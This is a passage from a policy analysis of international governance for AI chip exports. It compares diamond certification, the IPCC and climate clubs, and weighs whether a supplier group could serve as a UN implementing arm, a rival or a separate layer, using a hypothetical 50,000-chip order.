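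Both sides have a point, but the critics object mostly to what people claim the certificate proves. Governments could keep the controls and stop sellers from advertising the certificate as proof of ethical mining. Under a chip scheme, buyers would be similarly tempted to call their data centres UN-approved, even if officials had certified only that the chips reached the right address.

### How far chips resemble diamonds

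AI chips are easier to trace than rough diamonds, though both are small, valuable and likely to cross several borders. Diamonds can be dug from riverbeds, but only a few factories make advanced chips, and the maker can give each one a serial number or a cryptographic identity. The Kimberley Process certifies parcels of stones that are "not individualised", and a parcel can mix diamonds from several countries. A register of chips could show that a particular chip had gone missing, while diamond officials mostly compare weights and values.

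The harder difference is when the harm happens. A conflict diamond does harm when a rebel is paid for it, so a certificate only has to establish whether that has happened. Chip suppliers worry about what happens after delivery, but a seal and a certificate would cover only the journey, as would the cargo checks planned under Pax Silica.

A chip scheme could copy the Kimberley Process's peer review visits by sending teams to count chips in data centres. As with the diamond visits, the host country would have to consent. The counts would show whether chips had been resold, but not whether they were being misused.

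### The four questions

African producers started the talks, but the General Assembly asked for the scheme before anyone had written its rules, and later endorsed the finished scheme. This is the clearest mandate from a universal body in any of the cases so far. The mandate gave the scheme legitimacy and helped it attract nearly the whole trade, though it created no legal duty to join.

The Kimberley Process's participants write its rules by consensus. They tied their definition of conflict diamonds to UN resolutions, including "similar" ones the General Assembly might adopt later, but they decide for themselves whether to change the definition.

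Few countries with a stake in diamonds are outside the scheme, and those few can apply to join or attend as observers. Miners and their families have the most reason to feel unheard, because they depend on civil society groups that have no vote.

The British government says the Assembly has given the Kimberley Process a mandate to widen its definition of conflict diamonds. Participants have not done so, and the Assembly cannot make them. Many of the same governments belong to both bodies, but Russia, which has one of 193 votes in the Assembly, can veto decisions in the Kimberley Process.

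## The climate science panel and the climate clubs

Climate policy has long had a science panel and talks open to every government, as the UN now has for AI. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has assessed the science since 1988, and governments negotiate under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), a 1992 treaty that nearly every state has joined. Powerful governments have also set up small clubs alongside both. In function, these clubs are the closest precedent for a supplier group alongside the Panel and the Dialogue, although none of them controlled anything as hard to replace as an advanced chip.

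### How governments and authors share a report

The IPCC is made up of governments. Any member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization can take part, and the members decide by consensus on the budget, the timetable and the outline of each report. Scientists write the reports without pay. Outside experts review the first draft, and governments join them in reviewing the second.

Governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The synthesis report draws the other reports together, and governments adopt its longer text section by section. They only "accept" the chapters, which the IPCC (2018) defines as meaning that the chapters give a "comprehensive, objective and balanced view" of the subject but have not been discussed line by line.

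During an approval session, delegates argue over each sentence in turn, and authors in the room defend what the chapters support. In Berlin in 2014, for example, governments removed charts of emissions by country income group from a summary, but the charts stayed in the underlying report. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text of the Latest IPCC* describes a week-long session in 2023 at which countries including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia weakened the message.

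Authors keep control of the chapters, but a government's edit to the summary can still affect them. After a chapter is accepted, its authors may change it to make it consistent with the approved summary (IPCC, 2024).

Governments fight over the summary because it is the part people read. Hughes (2024), in *The Politics of Approval*, calls it the IPCC's most influential text, short enough to use in ministers' speeches and UN negotiations. Approval also helps, because a minister can't easily dismiss a sentence that the ministry's own officials agreed to.

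The UN's AI Panel can work quickly because governments do not have to approve its reports, as they do IPCC summaries. It published its first report less than five months after the General Assembly appointed its members. But if the panel found that chip controls did more harm than good, the US government could dismiss the finding as the opinion of 40 people. It could not dismiss an IPCC-style summary that way, because it would have approved the text, though it would also have had the chance to remove the finding beforehand.

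### Requests at arm's length

Keohane and Victor note that the IPCC also takes requests for technical information from other institutions, "at arm's length". The IPCC decides how to respond, and the other institution decides what to do with the answer.

Their example is the method for national emissions inventories. Governments need a common way to calculate the emissions they report, such as the methane from a herd of cattle, and the IPCC wrote one. Members of the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty under which each country sets its own climate target, later made that method compulsory for their reports.

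This arrangement would suit chips fairly well, because governments have no agreed way to count a country's computing power and the AI Panel's figures leave out who rents each cluster. A supplier group could ask the Panel to assess the methods of counting, then write the best one into its licences, without either body needing authority over the other.

Governments can still object to a report they collectively requested. In 2015 UNFCCC members asked the IPCC for a report on warming of 1.5°C. When the IPCC published it in 2018, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let that year's UN climate summit "welcome" it.

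### The dispute over 2028

Governments that control a science panel can also delay its work. Under the Paris Agreement, countries review their collective progress every five years, and the second of these "global stocktakes" ends in late 2028. Many rich countries, small island states and the least developed countries want the IPCC's next three main reports finished by then. *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) lists Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya among the countries that resist this deadline.

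Their case is stronger than it first looks. The IPCC selected the authors only in August 2025, and a small ministry would have to review three long reports within months. According to Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, India argues that haste would prevent scientists from developing countries from participating meaningfully. In addition, under all four timetables still being discussed in October 2026, only the first report would be ready by June 2028, when the stocktake's technical work ends. Still, a stocktake without a new report on how to cut emissions would probably suit an oil exporter such as Saudi Arabia.

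Governments failed at six meetings in a row to agree on a timetable for the IPCC's reports. The sixth, in Addis Ababa in October 2026, also ended without a budget (Carbon Brief, *Why a pivotal IPCC meeting in Ethiopia ended in 'profound disappointment'*, 2026). The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had warned that the reports could meet the 2028 deadline only if governments chose a timetable before the end of 2026.

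On 4 December they agreed on a budget for 2027 and put off talks on the timetable until March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Robert Vautard, co-chair of the working group on physical science, called the IPCC's press release on the deal "optimistic", even "misleading", because the work would go on under very difficult conditions. If Skea's warning was right, the countries that wanted a later date are getting much of what they asked for by not agreeing.

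No government could stall the AI Panel this way, because the General Assembly has already set its schedule at one report a year. Governments that dislike its work would have to challenge its mandate.

### After the United States left

The United States was the IPCC's largest funder. Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* calculates that the country provided about 30% of all voluntary contributions in the IPCC's history, or some $67 million. This was more than four times as much as the EU, the next-largest direct contributor, gave.

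President Trump ordered the United States out of the Paris Agreement in January 2025. The following month, American officials missed an IPCC plenary for the first time, reportedly because the administration barred them from attending. NASA ended its contract to support the IPCC's working group on cutting emissions, and the United States paid the IPCC nothing that year. On 7 January 2026, Trump directed the government to leave 66 international bodies, including the UNFCCC and the IPCC.

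The UNFCCC is a treaty that a member can leave a year after giving notice. The United States will leave on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' formal notification, *United States of America* (2026). The IPCC has no exit procedure, so a government leaves by no longer attending, nominating authors or paying.

The IPCC has carried on without the US government. Carbon Brief counted 55 authors from American institutions working on the next reports, and an alliance of US universities is raising money for travel that the government would normally cover. The IPCC's trust fund has shrunk by roughly 30% in recent years, partly because of the lost American money, but the IPCC costs only about $9 million a year to run, according to e-mc2.gr's *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*. A few wealthy countries could cover the gap, and other governments raised their contributions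 when Trump first cut American funding in 2017.

A science panel can apparently survive the loss of its strongest member for at least two years, mainly because it relies on volunteers and needs little money. The quarrel over dates has done more visible damage than the American departure. It began a year before the Americans stopped attending, and the loudest objectors are governments that stayed. The departure may still have made the quarrel harder to end, because the United States had often acted as a broker in the UN climate talks, as former American climate official Sue Biniaz told Carbon Brief.

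A strong state can also keep its influence over a process without taking part in it. In 2025 the Trump administration threatened tariffs and visa restrictions against those who backed a UN plan to cut shipping emissions, and governments postponed the plan. In a dispute over AI, the United States could also threaten to withhold chips.

American hostility would be a bigger problem for the AI Panel than for the climate panel in one respect. Scientists can measure the climate from any country, but money from other governments could not replace what American companies know about frontier AI.

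### Three clubs

President George W. Bush abandoned the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement that set emissions limits for rich countries. After criticism, his administration founded the Asia-Pacific Partnership with Australia, China, India, Japan and South Korea. Keohane and Victor describe all six as lacking strict Kyoto targets, but Japan had one.

The Partnership offered its members joint research and business opportunities in cleaner technology, with task forces for industries such as steel, cement and coal mining. The Bush administration meant it as an alternative to Kyoto, so it began as a rival to the UN process. It was a weak rival because, as Keohane and Victor explain, parts of the administration opposed any effort to limit warming, so the promised benefits lacked credibility. Australia ratified Kyoto anyway after a change of government in 2007. The members wound the Partnership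 up in 2011 and moved some of its projects to other energy groups.

The administration soon decided that six countries were too few. In 2007 it brought together sixteen large emitters before the UN climate summit in Bali, hoping to set more flexible rules of its own. Under President Obama the group became the Major Economies Forum, where leaders could bargain without involving nearly 200 governments. Obama used it to prepare UN agreements. In July 2009 its leaders recognised the scientific view that warming should not exceed 2°C, and that figure went into the Copenhagen Accord at the UN summit in December. Much the same group of states came to support the UN talks instead of competing with them, because the United States had changed its policy.

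That dependence on the host is also the Forum's weakness. It has no permanent secretariat and meets when the American president calls it. President Biden last gathered its leaders in 2023, and the Trump administration, which is leaving the UNFCCC, is unlikely to do so again. During Trump's first term, Canada, China and the EU started a similar ministerial meeting without the United States.

The **Climate Club** came from a 2015 proposal by the economist William Nordhaus, who argued that a club of countries should agree on a minimum carbon price and put a tariff on imports from countries outside. In his model, clubs without a penalty achieved very little, because countries could enjoy a cooler climate without paying for it. Germany took up the idea of a club during its G7 presidency in 2022. That December, Reuters reported, the G7 decided to set one up and asked the OECD and the International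 Energy Agency to host its interim secretariat.

The tariff was dropped. E3G's *A Climate Alliance for Industry Transformation* objected that even the word "club" was too exclusive and antagonised potential members. By May 2024 the Climate Club's *Update for the Steel Committee* (2024) described an "open, inclusive" forum of 38 governments, co-chaired by Germany and Chile, with steel and cement as its first subjects. Its leaders launched it at a UN climate summit, and it has not tried to replace the UN talks. It was still producing practical work in 2026, including the OECD's *Climate Club Financial Toolkit* (2026), a guide to paying for cleaner factories. It gives members advice and contacts, but few benefits that outsiders would badly miss.

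The modest record of the climate clubs is weak evidence that a chip club would achieve little. A climate club needs the big emitters as members, so it keeps admitting countries until membership has little value. A chip club would need only the suppliers, and outsiders would immediately feel the loss of their chips.

### Do loose arrangements adapt better?

Keohane and Victor think governments wanting action on climate should stop relying on one comprehensive treaty. They argue that nobody knows in advance which policies will work, that the most demanding promises depend on what other countries do, and that governments differ widely in what they are willing and able to do. A single treaty has to suit all of them and is hard to revise. Narrower institutions can move at different speeds, and a failure in one need not stop the rest.

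Climate change is also several problems, which call for different institutions. The best example is the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer. Keohane and Victor cite research suggesting that it did more than Kyoto to limit warming gases, and they note that some governments wanted to use it further. In 2016 its members did so, agreeing to phase down another family of warming industrial gases.

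Later events weakened other examples. Keohane and Victor counted as progress a 2009 promise by the G20, a group of large economies, to reduce fossil fuel subsidies. The promise had no firm deadline, and in 2022 the world's governments spent a record amount holding down fuel prices. In July 2010 they wrote that narrower climate institutions were "already thriving", but the Asia-Pacific Partnership closed within a year.

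The Paris Agreement does not fully support either side. Nearly every state joined it, which suggests that a universal agreement was more achievable than it seemed in 2010. But governments secured this broad participation by letting each country choose its own target, which is close to the kind of flexibility that Keohane and Victor favoured.

Loose links can also leave institutions on different schedules. The IPCC works in cycles of about seven years, while the stocktake takes place every five. Bomzan reports that the IPCC began considering the mismatch in 2017, and that a task group on it ended in deadlock. A single institution would have had one calendar, though its members might still have disagreed about it.

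Critics worry more about who gains from having many institutions. The political scientist Frank Biermann and colleagues warned in 2009 that small agreements can leave out weaker countries and that powerful states can pick the forum that suits them. Keohane and Victor partly allow for this by making their support conditional on six standards: coherence, effectiveness, determinacy (rules clear enough to follow), sustainability, accountability and epistemic quality (how well institutions handle knowledge).

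Their argument depends heavily on those conditions, and today's chip controls would fail at least two of them, because suppliers are not accountable to buyers and American rules keep changing. Flexibility helps when governments use it to correct mistakes, but a buyer planning a data centre may prefer a worse rule that does not change.

### The four questions

No UN body authorised the clubs. The United States set up the first two and the G7 set up the third, the Climate Club, although launching it at a UN summit gave it some of the UN's standing.

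None of the climate clubs had a control list, and they produced few rules of any kind. The host government largely set the agenda of the Major Economies Forum, while the Climate Club's members work through two co-chairs. At the IPCC, all member governments write the procedures by consensus, so even a small state can cause delays.

Countries outside the Asia-Pacific Partnership or the Major Economies Forum needed an invitation to take part. The Climate Club was open to any government with ambitious climate policies. Countries outside all three could still take part in the UNFCCC and contest anything a club brought to it.

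At Copenhagen, a group of about thirty leaders negotiated the accord with the 2°C figure. Several countries that had been left out refused to adopt it, so the summit only "took note" of the text. A year later, in Cancún, the UNFCCC's members accepted much of the same content over Bolivia's objection. The UNFCCC had little power to make the large emitters cut more, but the emitters needed its members' consent to turn their own bargain into a UN agreement.

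## Implementing arm, rival or separate layer: three arrangements worked through

No government has built a formal link between chip suppliers and a universal body, but several authors have proposed designs for one. They start from the nuclear trade principle that suppliers sell only to countries that accept safeguards. They disagree about who should write the safeguards, and that choice largely determines whether a supplier group would be an implementing arm, a rival or a separate layer.

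### Export controls as one side of a bargain

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes four institutions for frontier AI, meaning the largest and most capable models:

- **National regulation.** Companies would notify their government before training a model above a set amount of computing. Later they would also submit risk assessments, open their data centres to audits and have models tested before release.
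- **An International AI Agency.** It would write common safeguards, check that members follow them and help countries gain access to AI, much as the IAEA does for nuclear energy.
- **A Secure Chips Agreement.** Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant.
- **A US-led partnership.** Allied governments and companies would share the cost of training the most advanced models.

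The Secure Chips Agreement would make export controls part of a non-proliferation bargain. Belfield models it on Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which makes safeguards a condition of supply. Officials would check what the buyer's government had agreed to, as well as who the buyer was. A country that adopted the safeguards could import chips, and one that dropped them would lose access until it complied again.

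Belfield thinks chips suit this bargain because buyers can't usefully stockpile them. A country cut off today would have outdated hardware within a few years. There are also few sellers to coordinate. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, while each dual-use good on the nuclear suppliers' list has 6 to 59.

The suppliers would introduce the agreement in phases. They would begin with a register of advanced chips, which could work with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Next they would record who is responsible for each chip and audit some of the records at random. Later chips would contain security features, such as a way to check their location. A server sends the chip a coded request and times the response. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds is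 at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. The suppliers would withhold chips from countries outside the agency only in the last phase.

The weak point is the agency's membership. Belfield expects it to consist of US allies, without China, because of US-China rivalry, Chinese objections to the chip controls and fears of espionage. The suppliers and their allies would then write the safeguards, judge compliance and control the chips. The nuclear treaty differs because nearly every buyer has joined it. The group would become an implementing arm only if the agency opened to everyone or a universal body adopted its safeguards.

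Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling and foreign chipmaking, that large importers such as Saudi Arabia might resent it, and that China might see it as hostile. On the last point, Belfield replies that existing controls cut China off completely, while the agreement would offer it a way to regain access. This reply is weaker now than in 2024, because the United States considers licences for Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case and asks for limits on volume, not for Chinese AI safeguards.

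The US-led partnership could also undermine the bargain. In a later phase, suppliers might sell their best chips preferentially, or even exclusively, to the partnership for a time. A country outside the partnership that had accepted inspections in return for chips would then find the best ones reserved for the partnership.

All four institutions depend on the assumption that the best models will keep needing enormous amounts of computing. Belfield says they would make much less sense if developers found ways to do without it. China has produced a large share of notable models with a small share of known computing power, which casts some doubt on the assumption, though the country still seems eager to get more chips.

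### A council that writes the control list

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more drastic measure, a "Compute Pause Button" with which governments could stop anyone from training a model above a set amount of computing. One of the eight authors works for PauseAI, which campaigns for such a pause.

Under this plan, the G7, the OECD or the UN would convene a Global AI Oversight Council. The council would decide which chips need a licence, maintain the control list, sort buyers into classes and set how many chips each class may buy. National agencies would issue the licences. Inspectors would visit large buyers, and governments would tell one another about refusals and suspicious orders.

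Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the arrangement to taxation. A tax code sets the rules, employers withhold tax from wages, and auditors look for cheating afterwards. The comparison fits because a chip licence stops a bad sale in advance but can't detect what a buyer does later, so all three parts have to work.

The proposal leaves open which organisation should convene the council, although that choice would largely determine who belongs to it and how it relates to the UN. The G7 includes the United States and Japan but not South Korea or the Netherlands. The OECD includes all four, but not China or most of the countries that complain about access to chips. The UN includes China and those countries, but not Taiwan. A council under the G7 or the OECD would be a supplier group with some invited non-members, and probably a rival to the UN. Only a council under the UN could make the suppliers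 its implementing arm.

The proposal also includes production quotas and cites the oil cartel OPEC as one model for them. Quotas would be unwise for a group that wants the UN's endorsement, because it could not then answer the charge of being a cartel the way the nuclear suppliers do.

### Rules inside the chip

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, writes from a buyer's point of view. Anybody can download and run open-weight models. Gomes argues that restricting these models, or the computing they need, drives users towards smuggled chips, foreign cloud services and providers that nobody audits. Gomes would prefer to let the technology spread on hardware that can prove how people are using it.

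Gomes proposes three starting rules for new chips:

1. Any training run above a threshold produces a signed record of how much computing it used and on which hardware.
2. The most capable models run only on approved machines, so nobody can secretly copy them.
3. Chips report their status at regular intervals. If they miss a report they lose some functions, but they don't shut down at once.

A multilateral body would set the rules. Regional institutions such as the African Union or ASEAN would check the records and handle disputes, so buyers would not have to rely on American or European inspectors. No single government could slow down a country's chips, because the command would need digital signatures from several parties. Gomes compares this to nuclear weapons that need two people's authorisation.

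Some of the technology exists, but mostly for ordinary processors and small models. The most ambitious version, a sealed module that supervises an AI chip, is still a research project, and chips already in use would have limited protection or none. Gomes also cites a warning that even allied countries might avoid chips with a remote off-switch. The shared signatures are meant to address that worry, but buyers would still have to trust that the designers hadn't left a backdoor.

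Gomes accepts that export controls would remain with states and groups like the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so the proposal doesn't replace a chip-supplier group. It would give the group a standard, not written by its members alone, that it could require.

### One institution or many

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) finds good arguments both for and against a central institution for AI. A central body has more authority, and small countries can more easily afford to attend one meeting than ten. But it takes a long time to build. In trade talks, 19 countries needed 8 months in 1947 to agree on a 26% tariff cut, while the round that began in 1986 took 125 parties 91 months to reach 38%. A body that includes everyone also tends to have weak rules, because the strictest members must satisfy the most reluctant. The paper warns that a badly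 designed central body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation", because it would block better attempts.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Klein and Patrick, assumed there would be many institutions. It suggested that rich democracies treat UN standards as a minimum, adopt stricter ones among themselves, and then invite others to join. It also considered making access to AI conditional on safeguards, but doubted that the nuclear bargain would work for AI. Nuclear buyers had no suppliers other than Washington and Moscow, whereas AI buyers may turn to China if only Western countries impose conditions.

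In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) went further and called efforts to consolidate AI governance premature. They preferred a network of institutions, like those that run the internet, in which one institution can fail without stopping the others.

Governments have since built much more of the network than of the central institution. They have the Panel, the Dialogue, Pax Silica, the World AI Cooperation Organization and a growing body of national chip rules, but no International AI Agency, Secure Chips Agreement or council with a control list. The Carnegie Endowment paper had warned that rival coalitions might copy the Western clubs, and the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization looks much like such a coalition. Much of the network resulted from rivalry, so its growth is weak evidence that a network works better.

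### A request for 50,000 chips

In this hypothetical example, a country outside the supplier group wants to buy 50,000 Nvidia H200s for a national data centre. It belongs to the UN, is under no arms embargo and has joined neither Pax Silica nor the Shanghai organisation. Its universities, hospitals and companies would use the data centre, and the country would rent out the remaining capacity. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, the order is worth $1.5 billion.

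The suppliers could not treat this as a routine sale. An H200 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If the data centre reached 40% of that speed, a plausible rate for a large training run, its capacity would be:

50,000 × 990 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

At that rate the data centre could complete 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days. Belfield describes that amount as the usual trigger for extra scrutiny in 2024. The EU presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used a tenth as many operations, which the data centre could complete in about six days. The country could therefore train such a model, though it might never do so.

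### The group as an implementing arm

For the suppliers to carry out a UN policy, the UN first needs a policy. The 2025 resolution allows some of the steps towards one:

1. **The Panel publishes a thematic brief on computing.** It can do this on its own initiative. The brief could explain what a cluster of a given size can train and how reliably anyone can check its use.
2. **Governments reach a common understanding in 2027.** The consultations around the May meeting in New York could produce a sentence linking fair access to chips with safety practices at large data centres. This is possible under the resolution, but it requires agreement.
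3. **The Assembly endorses the standard.** It could do so at its review of the two bodies, through a new, non-binding resolution.
4. **Somebody certifies the buyers.** The resolution gives this job to nobody. The Assembly would have to create a body and find money for it, or the suppliers would have to accept certificates from national AI safety institutes or private auditors.

This would be slow. The Kimberley Process took 25 months from the Assembly's request to the first certificates. At that pace, a request in December 2027 would lead to working rules in January 2030. The H200 would be several generations old by then, so the standard would have to refer to amounts of computing rather than particular chips.

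Under such a system, the buyer's government would first apply for a certificate. The certifier would check that national law required safety tests before large training runs, that the data centre was secure against theft and that someone kept a register of the chips. Nvidia would then apply for an export licence. American officials would decide whether to grant it, using the certificate as their main evidence on safety.

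In return, the buyer would accept location checks and a yearly count of the chips, and agree to announce any training run above the threshold. If the United States refused the licence, the buyer could take the case to a review panel with members from supplying and buying countries. The panel could demand written reasons and a second decision, but it could hardly order a government to export.

If South Korea sold advanced memory to a country without a certificate, the other suppliers could ask for consultations, as members of the Australia Group do, and the Assembly could criticise the sale. The suppliers could apply more effective pressure by threatening to withhold equipment, because South Korean factories need Dutch lithography machines and American tools. If the United States made such a sale, the others would have far less to threaten it with. The nuclear suppliers had the same difficulty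 when the United States wanted an exemption for India.

### Obstacles to a formal link

The buyer says its data centre is civilian, but its army might rent part of it. Neither UN body may take up that question because both are limited to non-military matters. Every supplier government would consider it, so each would keep its own security check and could refuse a certified buyer without telling it why. Developing countries have objected to this treatment for decades under the nuclear and chemical treaties. Suppliers could reduce the damage by publishing how often they refuse certified buyers.

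The Panel has a duty not to prescribe, so it can't recommend that 50,000 chips, or any other number, should trigger an inspection. It could make conditional statements, for example that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have covered a certain share of the models with a dangerous ability. Governments would then choose the threshold. This obstacle is manageable as long as the Panel resists requests to choose for them.

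The United States cannot veto a General Assembly resolution, but an endorsed standard would have little effect if the country that designs most of the chips ignored it. The chip group could lose its most important member if it formally linked itself to the UN, just as the Zangger Committee's tie to the nuclear treaty kept France out. The United States might accept a text that praised safeguards it already used, but would probably reject one that gave the Assembly a say in its licences.

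Taiwan is not a UN member state, so an Assembly resolution inviting member states to apply the standard would not include it. Its government would have no vote on rules that its largest company had to follow. If the text mentioned Taiwan, Beijing would insist on describing it as part of China, and Taipei would object.

Taiwan's status makes a formal link awkward, but it probably wouldn't prevent one. The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected nuclear material in Taiwan for more than fifty years under an agreement that includes the United States, even though Taiwan lost its seat there too. The Kimberley Process recognised Taiwan's diamond controls without making it a participant. Taiwan could declare that it would follow the chip standard, and the suppliers could accept the declaration without asking the Assembly to do the same. American law already covers most of the advanced chips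 that TSMC makes, so exports would still be regulated in the meantime.

China has a vote on any UN standard and is also the main target of the chip controls. It would surely insist that the standard apply equally to everyone. It could then adopt the safeguards, obtain a certificate and ask to buy the chips. The United States would have to sell them or admit that safety was not its real condition for selling.

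No wording solves this, because the two governments disagree about what the controls are for. They might set that disagreement aside by limiting the standard to sales to third countries and leaving their own trade to direct talks. The standard would then cover the 50,000-chip request. But China would be endorsing a system that excluded it, and would want something in return.

### The group as a rival

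A rival group would claim the authority to decide which countries may have large amounts of computing power. It would keep a joint control list, write its own safety standard and assess the evidence without the Panel. Like Belfield's partnership, it would probably consult its members and leave the main decisions to Washington.

Members would share intelligence about the buyer's army, its cloud customers and its relations with China. They might ask for the same location checks and inspections as before, along with a promise to stay out of the Shanghai organisation. The American draft letter to partners in August 2026 contained a similar demand. A refused buyer could ask a friendly member to raise its case, but it could not appeal to anyone outside the group.

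So the buyer would look for another forum. It could ask for a statement in the Dialogue, where most governments care more about access than about safety conditions. It could support an Assembly resolution against discriminatory controls, as many countries supported China's texts on peaceful uses of technology. It might complain to the World Trade Organization or join the Shanghai organisation. None of these steps would get it chips, but each would make it harder for the group to present its standard as more than the suppliers' preference.

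Suppliers can forum shop too, usually with more success. Cihon and colleagues observe that the United States has led most successful cases. When a UN trade body took up intellectual property, rich countries moved the subject to a specialised agency and then to the WTO, over developing countries' protests. A rival chip group could take over safety standards in much the same way, leaving the Dialogue with training courses.

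The greater danger to the group is losing customers. An order for 50,000 chips would have taken at least a quarter of Huawei's estimated output of AI chips in 2025, when China itself was short of chips, so the buyer would have had little chance of getting them. As Chinese production grows, a buyer's threat to go elsewhere becomes more credible. The group would also lose that buyer's later orders, because the buyer would train its engineers on Chinese software and replace old chips with compatible ones.

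Even before then, the country could rent computing abroad, buy smuggled chips or run efficient open models on weaker hardware. Gomes would expect all three. The group would lose the $1.5 billion and no longer know what the buyer was doing.

Members would be tempted to defect for the same reasons. A member that approved the sale after the others had refused would gain a customer and some gratitude at the UN. The United States could punish it under the foreign direct product rule or cut off its supply of tools. But Dutch ministers already object to American pressure over lithography, and a group that often had to threaten its members would not stay together for long.

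### The group as a separate layer

As a separate layer, the group would coordinate licences and leave everything else to other institutions. It would neither claim to set world standards nor ask the UN to endorse its own. Of the three arrangements, this is the closest to what exists now, although the suppliers don't yet have a common policy to coordinate.

The United States would decide on the 50,000 chips under its own law, after checking whether another member had refused the same buyer. It would base its decision on Nvidia's application, intelligence and perhaps a site visit. The licence would list the safeguards. An American company can appeal against a refusal within the Commerce Department, but the buyer's government has no comparable right and would have to rely on diplomacy. If a member approved a sale that another had refused, the others could ask for an explanation and, at worst,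 stop sharing information with it.

This gives the buyer little more than it has now. Some informal links to the UN would help, and none of them needs a mandate:

- **Incident reports.** If someone stole a model from the new data centre, its operators could report the theft in a format that the suppliers and the Dialogue's participants both used, as Costa Rica has suggested.
- **A common way to count.** Licences could use a method of measuring computing power that the Panel had assessed, on the model of the climate panel's emissions inventories.
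- **Thresholds based on the Panel's findings.** The group could promise to review its limits after each annual report and explain any change.

A threshold is one example of how the last of these might work. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering a limit when developers reach the same performance with less computing. Suppose the licence allows training runs of up to 10²⁶ operations without special notice, and the Panel then reports that new methods need only a quarter as much for the same result. The suppliers lower the limit to 2.5 × 10²⁵. The buyer's data centre would now reach it in about 15 days instead of 58, so the buyer would have to give notice of more of its training runs.

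The Panel would not have prescribed anything, and the suppliers would have a better reason for the change than their own convenience. But if the limit only falls, it will eventually cover ordinary research, so the group would also need a rule for raising it when a feared danger did not appear. Computing limits also fail to catch some risks. For example, Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents.

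Informal links are weak because the suppliers can drop them. If the Panel published a finding that embarrassed the suppliers, they could stop citing the Panel the next day.

### Six criteria

Keohane and Victor's six criteria for climate institutions also help compare these three arrangements. Keohane and Victor rated the institutions built around the Kyoto Protocol poorly on all six. They also advise against comparing real arrangements with an ideal that nobody could build. The ratings below therefore assume versions that governments could plausibly set up by about 2030, and they cover the supplier group and the UN bodies together.

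| Criterion | Implementing arm | Rival | Separate layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | High | Low | Medium |
| Effectiveness | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Determinacy | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Sustainability | Low | Low | High |
| Accountability | Medium | Low | Low |
| Epistemic quality | Medium | Low | Medium |

**Coherence** means that the parts support one another. An implementing arm does best, because buyers would meet one safety standard at the UN and in their licences, while a rival would leave them with two standards. A separate layer avoids most open conflict, but nobody would make sure that its rules fitted what governments had agreed in the Dialogue.

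**Effectiveness** requires suitable rules as well as compliance. The implementing arm gets a low mark mainly because the United States would probably stay out and nobody would be available to inspect. If both changed, it would deserve the highest mark of the three. A rival could refuse sales immediately, but it would gradually lose buyers and the ability to see what they do. A separate layer could refuse sales just as quickly and would give buyers less reason to leave.

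**Determinacy** is moderate at best. A published UN standard would help the buyer plan its data centre, but the separate security check would remain unpredictable. National licensing rules are precise but change often, while a demand for political loyalty is both vague and unstable.

An arrangement has **sustainability** if only a large shock would upset it. An implementing arm could lose the Panel and the Dialogue, which the Assembly can end at its review, and one change of government in Washington could remove its main supplier. A rival depends on its members staying disciplined and its product staying scarce. A separate layer needs little agreement to continue, so it would survive even if its rules changed every year.

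**Accountability**, in Keohane and Victor's definition, includes a right to judge whether others have met their responsibilities and to impose sanctions if they haven't. An implementing arm would give buyers part of this, through annual reports and the review panel, but no power to punish a supplier. The other two arrangements offer buyers nothing comparable.

**Epistemic quality** depends on whether rules fit scientific knowledge and whether the people managing them can revise them. An implementing arm would have to use the Panel's evidence, which would give governments a stronger motive to pressure the Panel. A separate layer would leave the Panel freer from that pressure but could ignore its evidence. A rival would judge its own evidence, and few outsiders would believe the result.

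The low marks for effectiveness and sustainability matter most over the next few years, because an accountable system that the main supplier ignores would not get the buyer its chips or make its data centre safer. Someone who expects American policy to change could reasonably weigh the criteria differently.

### Britain's planned compact

A forum between the supplier group and the whole UN in size, such as the G20, might ease the separate layer's accountability problem. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

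The G20 suits this purpose because its members include suppliers (the United States, Japan, South Korea and the EU), large potential buyers (India, Brazil, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia) and China. If the members agreed on what an independent check should include, the country that wanted 50,000 chips could have one done and submit the result with its application. American officials could accept it without acknowledging any UN authority over exports. If they refused a country that had passed, other buyers could ask why.

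The compact doesn't exist yet, and the plan does not make it a chip agreement. The G20 works by consensus and has no permanent secretariat, and its 2009 promise on fossil fuel subsidies shows how little a G20 text can achieve. The Netherlands would have to speak through the EU, and Taiwan would again have no seat.
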